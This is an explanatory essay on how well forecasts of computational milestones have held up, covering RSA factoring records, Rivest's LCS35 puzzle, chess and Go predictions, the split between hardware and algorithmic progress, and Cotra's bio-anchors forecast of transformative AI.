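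### Forty quadrillion years

In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit product of two primes would take at least 40 quadrillion years. He assumed the best method then known and a machine that did one modular multiplication every nanosecond. He gave the estimate in a letter to Martin Gardner, who then challenged readers of his Scientific American column to decrypt a message protected by a 129-digit number, RSA-129, for a $100 prize. In *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article*, Cook points out the tension between such an enormous estimate and such a small bet.

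Volunteers factored the number in April 1994. Atkins, Graff and colleagues, who organised the effort, tried in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* to work out where Rivest's estimate of forty quadrillion years came from. On Rivest's machine, that is 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications. The fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 was probably Pollard's rho method, which needs about 4√p multiplications to find a prime factor p. For a 63-digit factor, that is at most 1.3 × 10^32, a tenth of Rivest's figure. Rivest had probably miscounted the zeros, although he no longer remembered how he got the figure.

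Correcting this mistake still leaves an estimate of four quadrillion years. Better factoring methods more than account for the remaining error. Atkins and colleagues estimated that the quadratic sieve could have factored RSA-129 on Rivest's imaginary machine in less than a day, if its memory had been fast enough. In practice, about 600 volunteers used more than 1,600 computers for about 220 days, with a combined average speed of roughly 1/360 of the imaginary machine's.

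| Difference from the 1977 estimate | Effect on running time | Equivalent hardware growth, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Probable miscounted zero | 10 times shorter | 5 years |
| Quadratic sieve instead of the rho method | 2.4 × 10^18 times shorter | 92 years |
| Real machines slower than the imaginary one | 360 times longer | −13 years |

Pooling computers still helped a lot. A good workstation of the time would have needed about 120 years, so the volunteers' combined computers were 200 times as fast. That gain equals more than 11 years of hardware growth.

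Rivest had estimated a running time, not a date. By his figure, computing power would have to double 55 times before the job could be done in one year, which extrapolates to 2060. Even that date is too early for the method he assumed, because the extrapolation starts from a machine that did not exist.

The estimate was out of date almost immediately. In 1978 the inventors published a running-time formula for a new factoring method by Richard Schroeppel. For a 125-digit number, the formula gives about 3.4 × 10^17 operations, which would take 11 years at one operation per nanosecond.

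Extrapolation was also difficult during the 1994 computation. In late December 1993, the organisers' fitted curve implied that the sieve would need to collect more than 13 million relations. Only about 8.2 million were needed, because relations combined faster towards the end than the curve predicted.

### Brent's line

Brent plotted the largest general number factored against the year, from 1964 to April 2000. The running time of the number field sieve depends mainly on the cube root of the number of digits, D. If computing power grows exponentially, that cube root should rise roughly in a straight line. The fitted line was

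D^(1/3) = (Y − 1928.6) / 13.24

For 309 digits, the cube root is 6.76, which gives Y = 2018.1. Brent offered this date "for what it is worth".

| Number | Digits | Date from the line | Date factored | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 232 | late 2009 | December 2009 | none |
| RSA-240 | 240 | late 2010 | December 2019 | 9 years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | early 2012 | February 2020 | 8 years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | early 2013 | September 2026 | 14 years |
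| RSA-896 | 270 | early 2014 | September 2026 | 12 to 13 years |
| General 1,024-bit number | 309 | early 2018 | not by 1 December 2026 | nearly 9 years so far |

The line's predictions were almost exactly right for nearly ten years, then much too optimistic. For late 2026 it predicts a record of about 410 digits.

Brent had given a good reason to doubt it. Earlier progress came from both hardware and new methods (Grace later tried to measure the share of each), and Brent thought the recent improvements in methods were unlikely to be repeated. From Moore's law alone, he expected the record to grow by three or four digits a year. From the 155-digit record of August 1999, that rate gives 236 to 263 digits by September 2026, close to the actual 270. Brent also predicted that 1,024-bit keys would remain secure for at least fifteen years without a completely new algorithm or a practical quantum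 computer, and no public factorization contradicted this.

The amount of effort people put into factoring explains much of the timing of the records. By the number field sieve formula, RSA-768 needed about 6,000 times as much work as the 1999 record, but hardware doubling every 18 months would have increased computing power only about 120 times. Larger projects and better programs must have made up the remaining factor of 50.

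After 2009 there were long gaps between records. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that factoring RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines. RSA-896 needs about 6.4 times as much work, according to the formula. If computing power doubled every 18 months, factoring RSA-896 by early 2024 would have been about as demanding as factoring RSA-250 had been, but nobody announced a factorization until 2026.

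Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, then set a record by factoring RSA-260 on 3 September. Stephen Weis broke it on 19 September by factoring RSA-896 with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as he reports in Weis (2026), *RSA-896*. According to Eisele (2026), *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, so the record came from better engineering and available hardware, not a new factoring method.

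Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years if the same software scales well. The roughly 1,100 GPUs implied by Weis's run would need ten months. Solving the equations could make the job harder, since it requires fast communication between machines. Even so, the job now looks affordable for a large organisation, and the absence of a 1,024-bit record may be due more to a lack of interest than to a lack of computing power.

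A simpler forecast from 2009 may still prove accurate. The RSA-768 team thought a 1,024-bit number would be about 1,000 times harder to factor than theirs, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. Computing power would have to double about ten times to match that, which would take until late 2024 at 18 months per doubling or late 2029 at 24 months.

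All these forecasts are for general numbers, which have no relatively small prime factor or special algebraic form that makes them easier to factor. Brent finished factoring a 309-digit number in 1995, but one of its prime factors had only 40 digits, which made it much easier to find. The record for numbers with a special algebraic form was 320 digits by 2012, according to LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*.

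Brent fitted another line to the largest factors found by the elliptic curve method, whose running time depends mainly on the size of the factor. The line predicted a 70-digit factor in 2010, and researchers found one with 73 digits in March of that year. A 79-digit factor followed in August 2012, more than two years earlier than the line predicted.

### LCS35: a puzzle built from a hardware forecast

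In 1999 Rivest used a hardware forecast to design a puzzle that should take 35 years to solve. The puzzle, called LCS35, marked the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a given 616-digit number and keeps the remainder. The solver then does the same with each new remainder, for a total of 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. The final result unlocks a message.

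Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so splitting the steps among a thousand computers would save no time. Rivest knew the two primes that multiply to n, which let him reduce the enormous exponent first and get the answer with a few thousand multiplications. Anyone who factored n could do the same, but n has about 2,048 bits.

This design removed most of the uncertainty that affects other forecasts. Rivest knew the exact number of steps, and adding more computers could not speed up the work, so he mainly had to predict how fast one machine could square a number.

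In *Description of the LCS35 Time Capsule Crypto-Puzzle* (1999), Rivest assumed that the solver would start at 3,000 squarings a second and move to the fastest available machine every year. He expected chip speeds to rise about 13-fold by 2012, when clock rates would reach 10 GHz, and another fivefold by 2034.

Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. The computer averaged about 720,000 squarings a second, 240 times Rivest's starting rate and about 11 times the rate Rivest had assumed for those years.

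Fabrot's processor ran at about 4 GHz, well below the 10 GHz that Rivest had expected, so clock speeds did not cause the error. But the processor did much more in each clock cycle. For example, a processor that multiplies 64-bit numbers needs only a quarter as many elementary multiplications as a 32-bit one to square a long number in the usual way. Fabrot also used a highly optimised arithmetic library, and Rivest's starting rate may have been low even for 1999.

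A few weeks later, a team led by Simon Peffers also solved the puzzle, after only about two months of computing. They used a programmable chip whose circuit did many of the small multiplications within each squaring at the same time. The squarings had to be done one after another, but the work within each one could be split up. The chip averaged about 15 million squarings a second, about 200 times the scheduled rate.

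Under Rivest's assumptions, someone who began in late 2015, as Fabrot did, would have finished in 2035, less than two years after someone who began in 1999. The gap is small because the early machines would have done so few of the squarings.

A designer who chooses the date and calculates the work cannot rely on the logarithm to shrink errors. If Rivest had assumed that speed would double every 18 months, he would have set about 27,000 times as many squarings, which would have taken Fabrot's computer about 95,000 years. Squaring speed actually doubled about every 2.3 years between 1999 and the middle of Fabrot's run. The 18-month rule would have caused a much larger error than Rivest's cautious forecast did, in the opposite direction.

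### When a better method changes the date

A new method can greatly reduce the computation a problem needs, as the number field sieve did for factoring. In 1994 Atkins and colleagues estimated that factoring a 512-bit number with the older quadratic sieve would take at least 500,000 MIPS-years. They expected the number field sieve to do better but declined to make a firm prediction. In 1999 a team used the number field sieve to factor a 512-bit number in about 8,000 MIPS-years, less than a sixtieth of the quadratic sieve estimate. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a forecast that assumed the quadratic sieve would have been about nine years too late.

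Users of the quadratic sieve suspected that RSA-129 would be its last big factorization, but in July 2026 a team used it on GPUs to factor a 512-bit number, according to Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*.

Some of the theoretical results of 2026 have much less practical effect. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and researchers had long assumed that the work must grow essentially as n². For all-pairs shortest paths, which is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, they assumed growth of n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995, using a proof produced by an AI model.

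For 3SUM, the new algorithm saves a factor of n^0.0008. The saving is less than 2% for a list of a billion numbers and reaches a factor of two only at about 10^376 numbers. Any extra overhead in the algorithm could easily cancel the gain for lists of realistic length. The result still matters in theory because researchers had used the old limits to argue that many other problems were hard.

The improvement for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, is larger. The standard method takes about n log n operations. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) are enough, and that no method can do better in the standard linear-circuit model, as Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026). For a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. At that size, the new method would be about 4.5 times faster if both methods had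 the same overhead, but slower if its overhead were five times as large. It would not have helped with LCS35 either, because 616-digit numbers are too short for Fourier-based multiplication to be faster.

Factoring has a similar gap between theory and practice. Until 2026, the best proven upper bound for factoring a number N without random choices was about N^(1/5) steps. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) gave a computer-checked proof that the exponent can be made as small as desired for large enough numbers. This greatly improved the proven bound, but people who set factoring records were already using methods whose speed nobody had proved. For RSA-896, N^(1/5) is about 10^54 steps, while Weis's 30 GPU-years come to only about 10^23 operations, even at 10^14 operations a second.

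In November Google's AI system Cogentic went further, proving an upper limit on factoring time with the same general growth as the number field sieve's running time. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) describes the result as a theoretical advance that poses no practical threat to encryption. The proof does not change forecasts that already assumed factoring could be this fast.

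### The 1,024-bit weaknesses announced in November 2026

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on old 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper. The two methods have different consequences for factoring forecasts.

One result reduces the computation needed to forge digital signatures. Forging a signature does not necessarily require finding the secret primes, so this result does not bring the date of a 1,024-bit factorization any closer. It does show that 1,024-bit RSA may be broken before anyone factors a 1,024-bit number.

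The other concerns factoring many keys in bulk, where sharing work can greatly reduce the average computation per key without much reducing the computation needed for the first. Revising Brent's date would require knowing how much computation a single factorization takes. The announcement was not a factoring record. On 1 December the largest publicly factored RSA number still had 896 bits, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*.

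Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against both attacks. The same site estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number with the number field sieve is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder than factoring RSA-896. Computing power would have to double about 35 times to make up the difference, which would take until about 2079 at 18 months per doubling. This date assumes that nobody finds a better method or builds a large quantum computer.

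In 2019 researchers thought that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take a quantum computer with about 20 million qubits, its basic units. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reduced this to one million, and a later proposal needs fewer than 100,000, according to Aaronson's *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*. Better methods cut the requirement about 200-fold, which is equivalent to nearly eight doublings in the number of qubits.

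## How much of each error came from size, hardware, algorithms or effort

Nearly every forecast based on computing power assumed a rate of hardware growth, usually a doubling every 18 or 24 months. Tests of such trends on past data suggest that errors in this rate alone usually put a ten-year forecast off by two to four years.

### How well hardware trends predict

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of yearly costs and production for each of 62 technologies, including computer hardware, chemicals and energy. For each year, they fitted a rule to the earlier data only, predicted later costs and compared the predictions with the actual costs.

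One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law did slightly better, but the two rules gave nearly the same forecasts because production usually grew exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, so getting the same date from both is only weak evidence that the date is right.

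Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected their forecast of the cost of home solar power to be off by a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled this growth in error. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and each shock shifts all later costs. If a forecaster estimates the constant from m years of data, the squared error τ years ahead grows in proportion to

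τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from a wrong estimate of the constant. Farmer and Lafond tested this on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was also slightly slower than forecast.

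The table below applies their corrected formula to their estimates for three kinds of hardware. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the typical error. Dividing the error in cost by the yearly rate of improvement gives the error in years.

| Hardware | Time for cost to halve | Typical error, 10 years ahead | Typical error, 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 17 months | factor of 3.2, or 2.3 years | factor of 6.1, or 3.6 years |
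| Memory (DRAM) | 18 months | factor of 6.2, or 4.1 years | factor of 18, or 6.4 years |
| Hard disks | 14 months | factor of 5.3, or 2.9 years | factor of 16, or 4.8 years |

These figures assume that the forecaster chose the right kind of hardware. At the rates in the table, disk space becomes about 330 times cheaper in ten years, but memory only 90 times cheaper. Disk speed improved more slowly than processor speed. When Schaeffer and colleagues built their checkers tables, the stages that depended mainly on disk access took about 80% of the time, so doubling processor speed alone would have saved only about 10%.

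After about 2005, the speed of a single processor core also grew much more slowly, and chip makers added more cores instead. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that hardware had become about 20 times faster for their software in two decades, which is a doubling roughly every four and a half years. Doubling every 18 months would have made it thousands of times faster. The slowdown matters little for jobs that many processors can share, such as most of the work in factoring, but much more for a sequential puzzle like LCS35.

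### How much better algorithms added

Grace looked for evidence of algorithmic progress in six areas. Where possible, she used tests on fixed hardware. Elsewhere, she subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement.

| Area | Rate of progress | Contribution of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | 5–15% a year in competitions | nearly all, since hardware changed little |
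| Game playing | chess, 50 Elo points a year; Go, one stone a year | about half |
| Factoring | 5.5 digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulations | exponential growth in effective speed | about half |
| Operations research | some solvers doubled in speed each year | all, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | no estimate |

Grace concluded that, overall, gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If that means algorithms produced at least half as many doublings of performance as hardware, and at most the same number, a forecast that counts only hardware should predict a wait 1.5 to 2 times the actual one. A problem forecast to take 20 years would then be solved in 10 to 13.

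Grace's best data don't support her range very well. In the SAT competitions, industrial and handcrafted problems took 19% less time each year, so speed doubled about every 3.3 years. That is less than half the rate of hardware that doubles every 18 months. Her weighting probably understated this progress, but a larger problem is that researchers had often chosen her faster examples, from physics and operations research, because they improved quickly.

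Newer estimates also depend on the choice of problems. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced this bias by taking 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. A family contains all the algorithms that solve the same problem exactly, such as sorting a list. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously. The rate also depended on the amount of data:

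| Items of data | Median improvement a year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Grace found something similar in the SAT competitions. Solving became 9% faster a year for problems that initially took less than a second, and 24% faster a year for those that took more than 100 seconds. Milestones are usually hard problems, so errors in predicting algorithmic progress affect forecasts about them more than an average over all problems suggests. Sherry and Thompson also found that algorithms improve in rare, large jumps, which are harder to extrapolate than steady growth in hardware.

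Studies of a single problem can disagree widely too. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that software for mixed-integer programming, a kind of planning problem, doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. Koch and colleagues measured a 50-fold gain from 2001 to 2020, or a doubling about every three and a half years. They considered their figure too low because the old software could not solve many of the problems that new software solves in seconds.

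*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews estimates from several fields and concludes that better algorithms often have the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years. That is much faster than the median textbook algorithm has improved, probably because researchers tend to study areas where progress is already visible.

### The dated forecasts together

The table below includes forecasts that gave a date or deadline for a definite milestone. It leaves out vague dates such as "the near future" and claims that something would not happen before a certain year. The table treats a deadline as the predicted date, so Feng-hsiung Hsu's Go forecast counts as one year too late and Bowling's as four years too late, although both were right as worded.

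| Made | Forecast | Predicted | Reached | Error in years | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Chess champion loses (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | 1997 | 30 early | size |
| 1965 | Checkers solved (Bellman) | 1975 | 2007 | 32 early | size |
| 1965 | Chess endings solved (Bellman) | 1975 | disputed | 37 early on one reading | target |
| 1968 | Program beats David Levy (McCarthy) | 1978 | 1989 | 11 early | algorithm |
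| 1986 | Chess champion loses (Levy's graph) | 1994 | 1997 | 3 early | unclear |
| 1989 | Same (Berliner) | 1993 | 1997 | 4 early | unclear |
| 1989 | Same (Feng-hsiung Hsu) | 1994 | 1997 | 3 early | unclear |
| 1989 | Same (Kaufman) | 1995 | 1997 | 2 early | unclear |
| 1989 | Same (median of 43 experts) | 2000 | 1997 | 3 late | unclear |
| 1989 | Same (Hyatt) | 2000 | 1997 | 3 late | unclear |
| 1989 | Same (Levy, when surveyed) | 2014 | 1997 | 17 late | unclear |
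| 1990 | Same (Deep Thought team) | 1992 | 1997 | 5 early | effort and size |
| 1993 | Same (Hyatt) | 2010–2020 | 1997 | 13–23 late | size |
| 1993 | Champion loses one game (Wedding) | 1996 | 1996 | none | none |
| 1993 | Champion loses a match (Wedding) | 2020 | 1997 | 23 late | unclear |
| 1997 | Best Go players lose (Hut) | 2097 | 2016 | 81 late | algorithm |
| 1999 | LCS35 solved (Rivest) | 2034 | 2019 | 15 late | hardware and algorithm |
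| 2000 | 1,024-bit number factored (Brent) | 2018 | not yet | almost 9 early so far | algorithm and effort |
| 2000 | 70-digit factor found (Brent) | 2010 | 2010 | none | none |
| 2005 | Checkers solved (Chinook team) | 2006 | 2007 | 1 early | effort |
| 2007 | Best Go players lose (Feng-hsiung Hsu) | 2017 | 2016 | 1 late | algorithm, partly cancelled |
| 2010 | Seven-piece chess tables (Regan) | 2015 | 2012 | 3 late | effort |
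| 2011 | Best Go players lose (Yamashita) | 2015 | 2016 | 1 early | unclear |
| 2014 | Same (Coulom) | 2024 | 2016 | 8 late | algorithm and effort |
| 2015 | Same (Bowling) | 2020 | 2016 | 4 late | unclear |

Hardware was a main source of error in only one of the 13 forecasts with an identifiable cause. Algorithms contributed to the error in six, effort in five and size in four. The cause is unclear in another ten because the forecaster gave only a date, or extended a trend that already combined several causes. These labels are judgements, and someone else might classify a few differently.

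The table omits the 1990 and 2002 surveys because they predicted how strong programs would be in a fixed year rather than when they would reach a milestone. Of the surveys' two misses with known dates, the one for awari came mainly from effort, and the one for Othello came from a mix of algorithms, hardware and effort.

### Why the shares depend on the order

A SAT experiment shows how hard it can be to divide progress between causes. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new programs on a 1999 computer and a 2019 one, using 200 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. The table gives the number of problems that the best old program and the best new program solved on each computer.

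| | Programs from 1996–2003 | Programs from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 73 | 106 |
| 2019 computer | 93 | 195 |

Replacing both the program and the computer adds 122 solved problems. The new program accounts for 33 of them (27%) if it is introduced before the new computer, and 102 (84%) if it is introduced after. Neither share is more correct, and they differ because new programs gain much more from new hardware than old ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes a similar problem with language models, where the measured progress of algorithms depends on the amount of computing and the baseline chosen.

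The formula for a predicted date has the same property, because the wait is the doubling time D multiplied by the number of doublings N. Errors about size, algorithms and effort all change N, so they simply add up when measured in doublings. A hardware error changes D, which multiplies everything else. If the true values are D + ΔD and N + ΔN, the forecast misses by

N × ΔD + D × ΔN + ΔD × ΔN

The last term belongs to both errors, so its share depends on which one the calculation corrects first.

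### Three errors worked through

Deep Thought needed about 360 more rating points to reach Deep Blue's apparent strength in 1997. At the team's figure of 77 points per doubling of speed, that meant 4.7 doublings. One doubling every 18 months from August 1988 would have put the win in August 1995. Speed actually doubled every 13 months, but each doubling added only 45 points, so the gain took eight doublings, until spring 1997.

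| Corrected first | Effect of faster growth in speed | Effect of smaller gain per doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in speed | 23 months earlier | 43 months later | 20 months later |
| Gain per doubling | 40 months earlier | 60 months later | 20 months later |

Either way, the forecast was less than two years off only because two much larger errors mostly cancelled out. The faster growth came mainly from custom chips and IBM's money, so most of it counts as effort. Dividing it further would require knowing the full cost of each machine. The smaller gain per doubling was a size error, although the chess knowledge the team added probably hid part of it.

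Brent's forecast was that a 1,024-bit number would be factored 18.5 years after the 512-bit record of August 1999. Factoring the larger number takes 7.5 million times as much work, or 22.8 doublings. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, it would provide 12.3 of those doublings, and better methods and larger budgets would have to provide the other 10.5.

By early 2018 the record was still RSA-768, 12.6 doublings above the 1999 record. The shortfall was 10.2 doublings, almost exactly the amount that methods and budgets had to contribute to keep up with the line. On this calculation, hardware caused none of the error. But if the hardware available to factoring teams doubled only every 24 months, it caused 3.1 doublings of the shortfall, and methods and budgets caused 7.1. The sources don't include a hardware series for these teams, so it is unclear which split is closer.

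By September 2026, the factoring of RSA-896 had brought the total to 17.9 doublings in 27 years, or one every 18 months. Moore's law alone would have predicted this long-run rate.

Rivest fixed the amount of work in the LCS35 puzzle, so there was no size error. Fabrot's computer ran about 11 times faster than scheduled, though its clock was 40% as fast as Rivest expected. It must therefore have done at least 27 times as much useful work per clock cycle as he assumed. The move to 64-bit arithmetic could explain a factor of four. The remaining factor of about seven combines other processor improvements, better software and a starting rate that may have been too low. Separating these would require running Fabrot's program on a 1999 computer and a 1999 program on Fabrot's computer.

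### Whether the errors follow a pattern

Bellman's chess forecast has no agreed outcome, which leaves 24 forecasts to test. The tests use the middle of Hyatt's range and count Brent's error, which is not yet final, as nine years. Eleven forecasts were early, 11 were late and two were exact, so there is no overall bias. The median error was four years, about what uncertainty about hardware alone could produce over a decade.

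The balance between early and late forecasts changed over time. All three forecasts made before 1970 gave dates that were too early, by 11 to 32 years, while four of the five Go forecasts gave dates that were too late. The 1990 and 2002 surveys are little help in judging this change, because they left little room for a forecast to be late.

Forecasts that predicted longer waits had larger errors. The rank correlation between the predicted wait and the size of the error was 0.62, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a forecast can be 81 years late only if it predicts a very long wait. The correlation falls to 0.37 when the actual wait is used instead. With 24 independent forecasts, a correlation that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

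Eight forecasts used an explicit trend or calculation: Levy's graph, the Deep Thought team's, Rivest's, both of Brent's, the Chinook team's, Hsu's for Go and Yamashita's. Their median error was two years and their largest was 15. The other 16 forecasts had a median error of six years and a largest error of 81. A rank test gives about a 7% probability of a difference this large by chance. Berliner, Hsu and Kaufman may also have relied on trends in 1989. Moving them to the first group widens the gap, with medians of three years and 11.

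Explicit calculation did better in this comparison, but the evidence is weaker than 24 independent forecasts would provide. Eleven of the forecasts depend on the result of one chess match and five on the result of one Go match. Feng-hsiung Hsu also contributed to three of the forecasts. The fairest single comparison is between Levy's graph and his later personal estimate, and the graph did far better.

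### Which forecasts and examples survive

Grace's SAT data show how much the choice of problems can distort a record of progress. One researcher had picked examples to illustrate fast progress, including a problem whose solution time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. But the industrial and handcrafted problems that reappeared in consecutive competitions took only 35% less time after two years. Grace therefore recommends giving more weight to competitions and to problems that people chose before they knew how much progress there would be.

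Forecasts are filtered in a similar way, since few people would remember an unknown programmer who guessed 1997 for chess. Tables like this one also tend to omit milestones that nobody has reached, which hides forecasts that were too early. The effect of leaving out vague forecasts is harder to predict, since "the near future" was too optimistic for checkers and "many decades" was too pessimistic for Go.

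Predictions of breakthrough technologies in MIT's *Technology Review* were also poor, according to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. The paper suggests that forecasters might do better by following technologies that improve rapidly over decades, such as computer chips, than by looking for scientific breakthroughs.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like non-experts'. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala could test the predictions' agreement with each other better than their accuracy.

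## What the record implies for forecasts of AI capabilities

Most of the predicted dates for human-level AI are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But many of the forecasts depend on estimates of computing power, spending and algorithmic progress, which researchers can already compare with what happened.

### From brains to training runs

Early forecasts of general AI based on computing power estimated when a computer would match the human brain. In 1998 Moravec estimated the computing speed needed to do the work of the retina, then scaled this up to the whole brain and got about 10^14 operations a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied the number of connections between neurons by how often they fire and got 2 × 10^16. The two estimates differ by a factor of 200, or 11 years if computing power doubles every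 18 months. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kurzweil predicted in about 2000 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive in the late 2020s.

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. Modern AI models get their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on a huge set of examples. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For a model about as powerful as the brain, her formula is

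training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model does in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Her central estimate is 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain.
- P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14.
- K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α about 0.8.
- H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped.

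Cotra called the horizon, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. It might be a second for predicting the next word of a text, or years for a skill whose results take years to appear. Because the rest of the estimate is multiplied by H, the choice of horizon can change the result by a factor of a billion.

She also made three estimates using other methods. For one, she counted the computation a brain does while a person grows up. For another, she assumed that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. For the largest, she counted the computation done by every nervous system since neurons evolved. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at a time, most no more complex than a nematode worm, and that together they did 10^25 FLOP a second for about 10^16 seconds.

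In the forecast formula, these estimates are values of W, the work required. C0 is the largest training run that a developer could afford in 2025. Cotra assumed a budget of $1 billion, which would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP at the prices she assumed. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, spending to double every two years, and better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to 3.5 years. With a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms, these trends add up to 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year. A tenfold change in W is 3.3 doublings, so it moves the forecast date by 2.6 years.

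The medians below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and the weights come from Cotra. The dates come from a simplified calculation that keeps growth constant at 1.3 doublings a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 |
| Brain-like model, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% | 2039 |
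| Parameters equal to the bytes in the genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2041 |
| Brain-like model, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2045 |
| Brain-like model, horizon up to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% | 2052 |
| All nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% | 2062 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough. Cotra's full model also limited how much spending could grow, prices could fall and algorithms could improve, which makes the later dates even later. It gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

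### How Cotra's inputs turned out

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with Epoch's later data. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. Effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra had not modelled.

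If computing power grows 10.7-fold per year, a tenfold increase takes just under a year. The dates in the table would run from 2026 to 2039, and the middle estimate would move from 2045 to 2033. If the largest training run of 2025 was ten times smaller than Cotra assumed, each date would be a year later.

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because researchers could not work directly on reducing the computation TAI needs before anyone had built it. Keeping 16 months would have moved the middle date only from 2045 to 2041, so the longer halving time accounts for a small part of the error. According to Astral Codex Ten, the error arose because matching the 2012 program had become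 an easy task, while methods improve faster on hard ones. Grace found the same pattern in the SAT competitions.

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that the cost of developing a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looks for newer models that match older ones with less computation, finds a very wide range of rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds only about an eightfold improvement in small training runs, but an estimated 3,360-fold improvement in runs of the size common in 2023. It attributes 72% of the gain in large runs, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer. This jump, like those in textbook algorithms, is hard to extrapolate.

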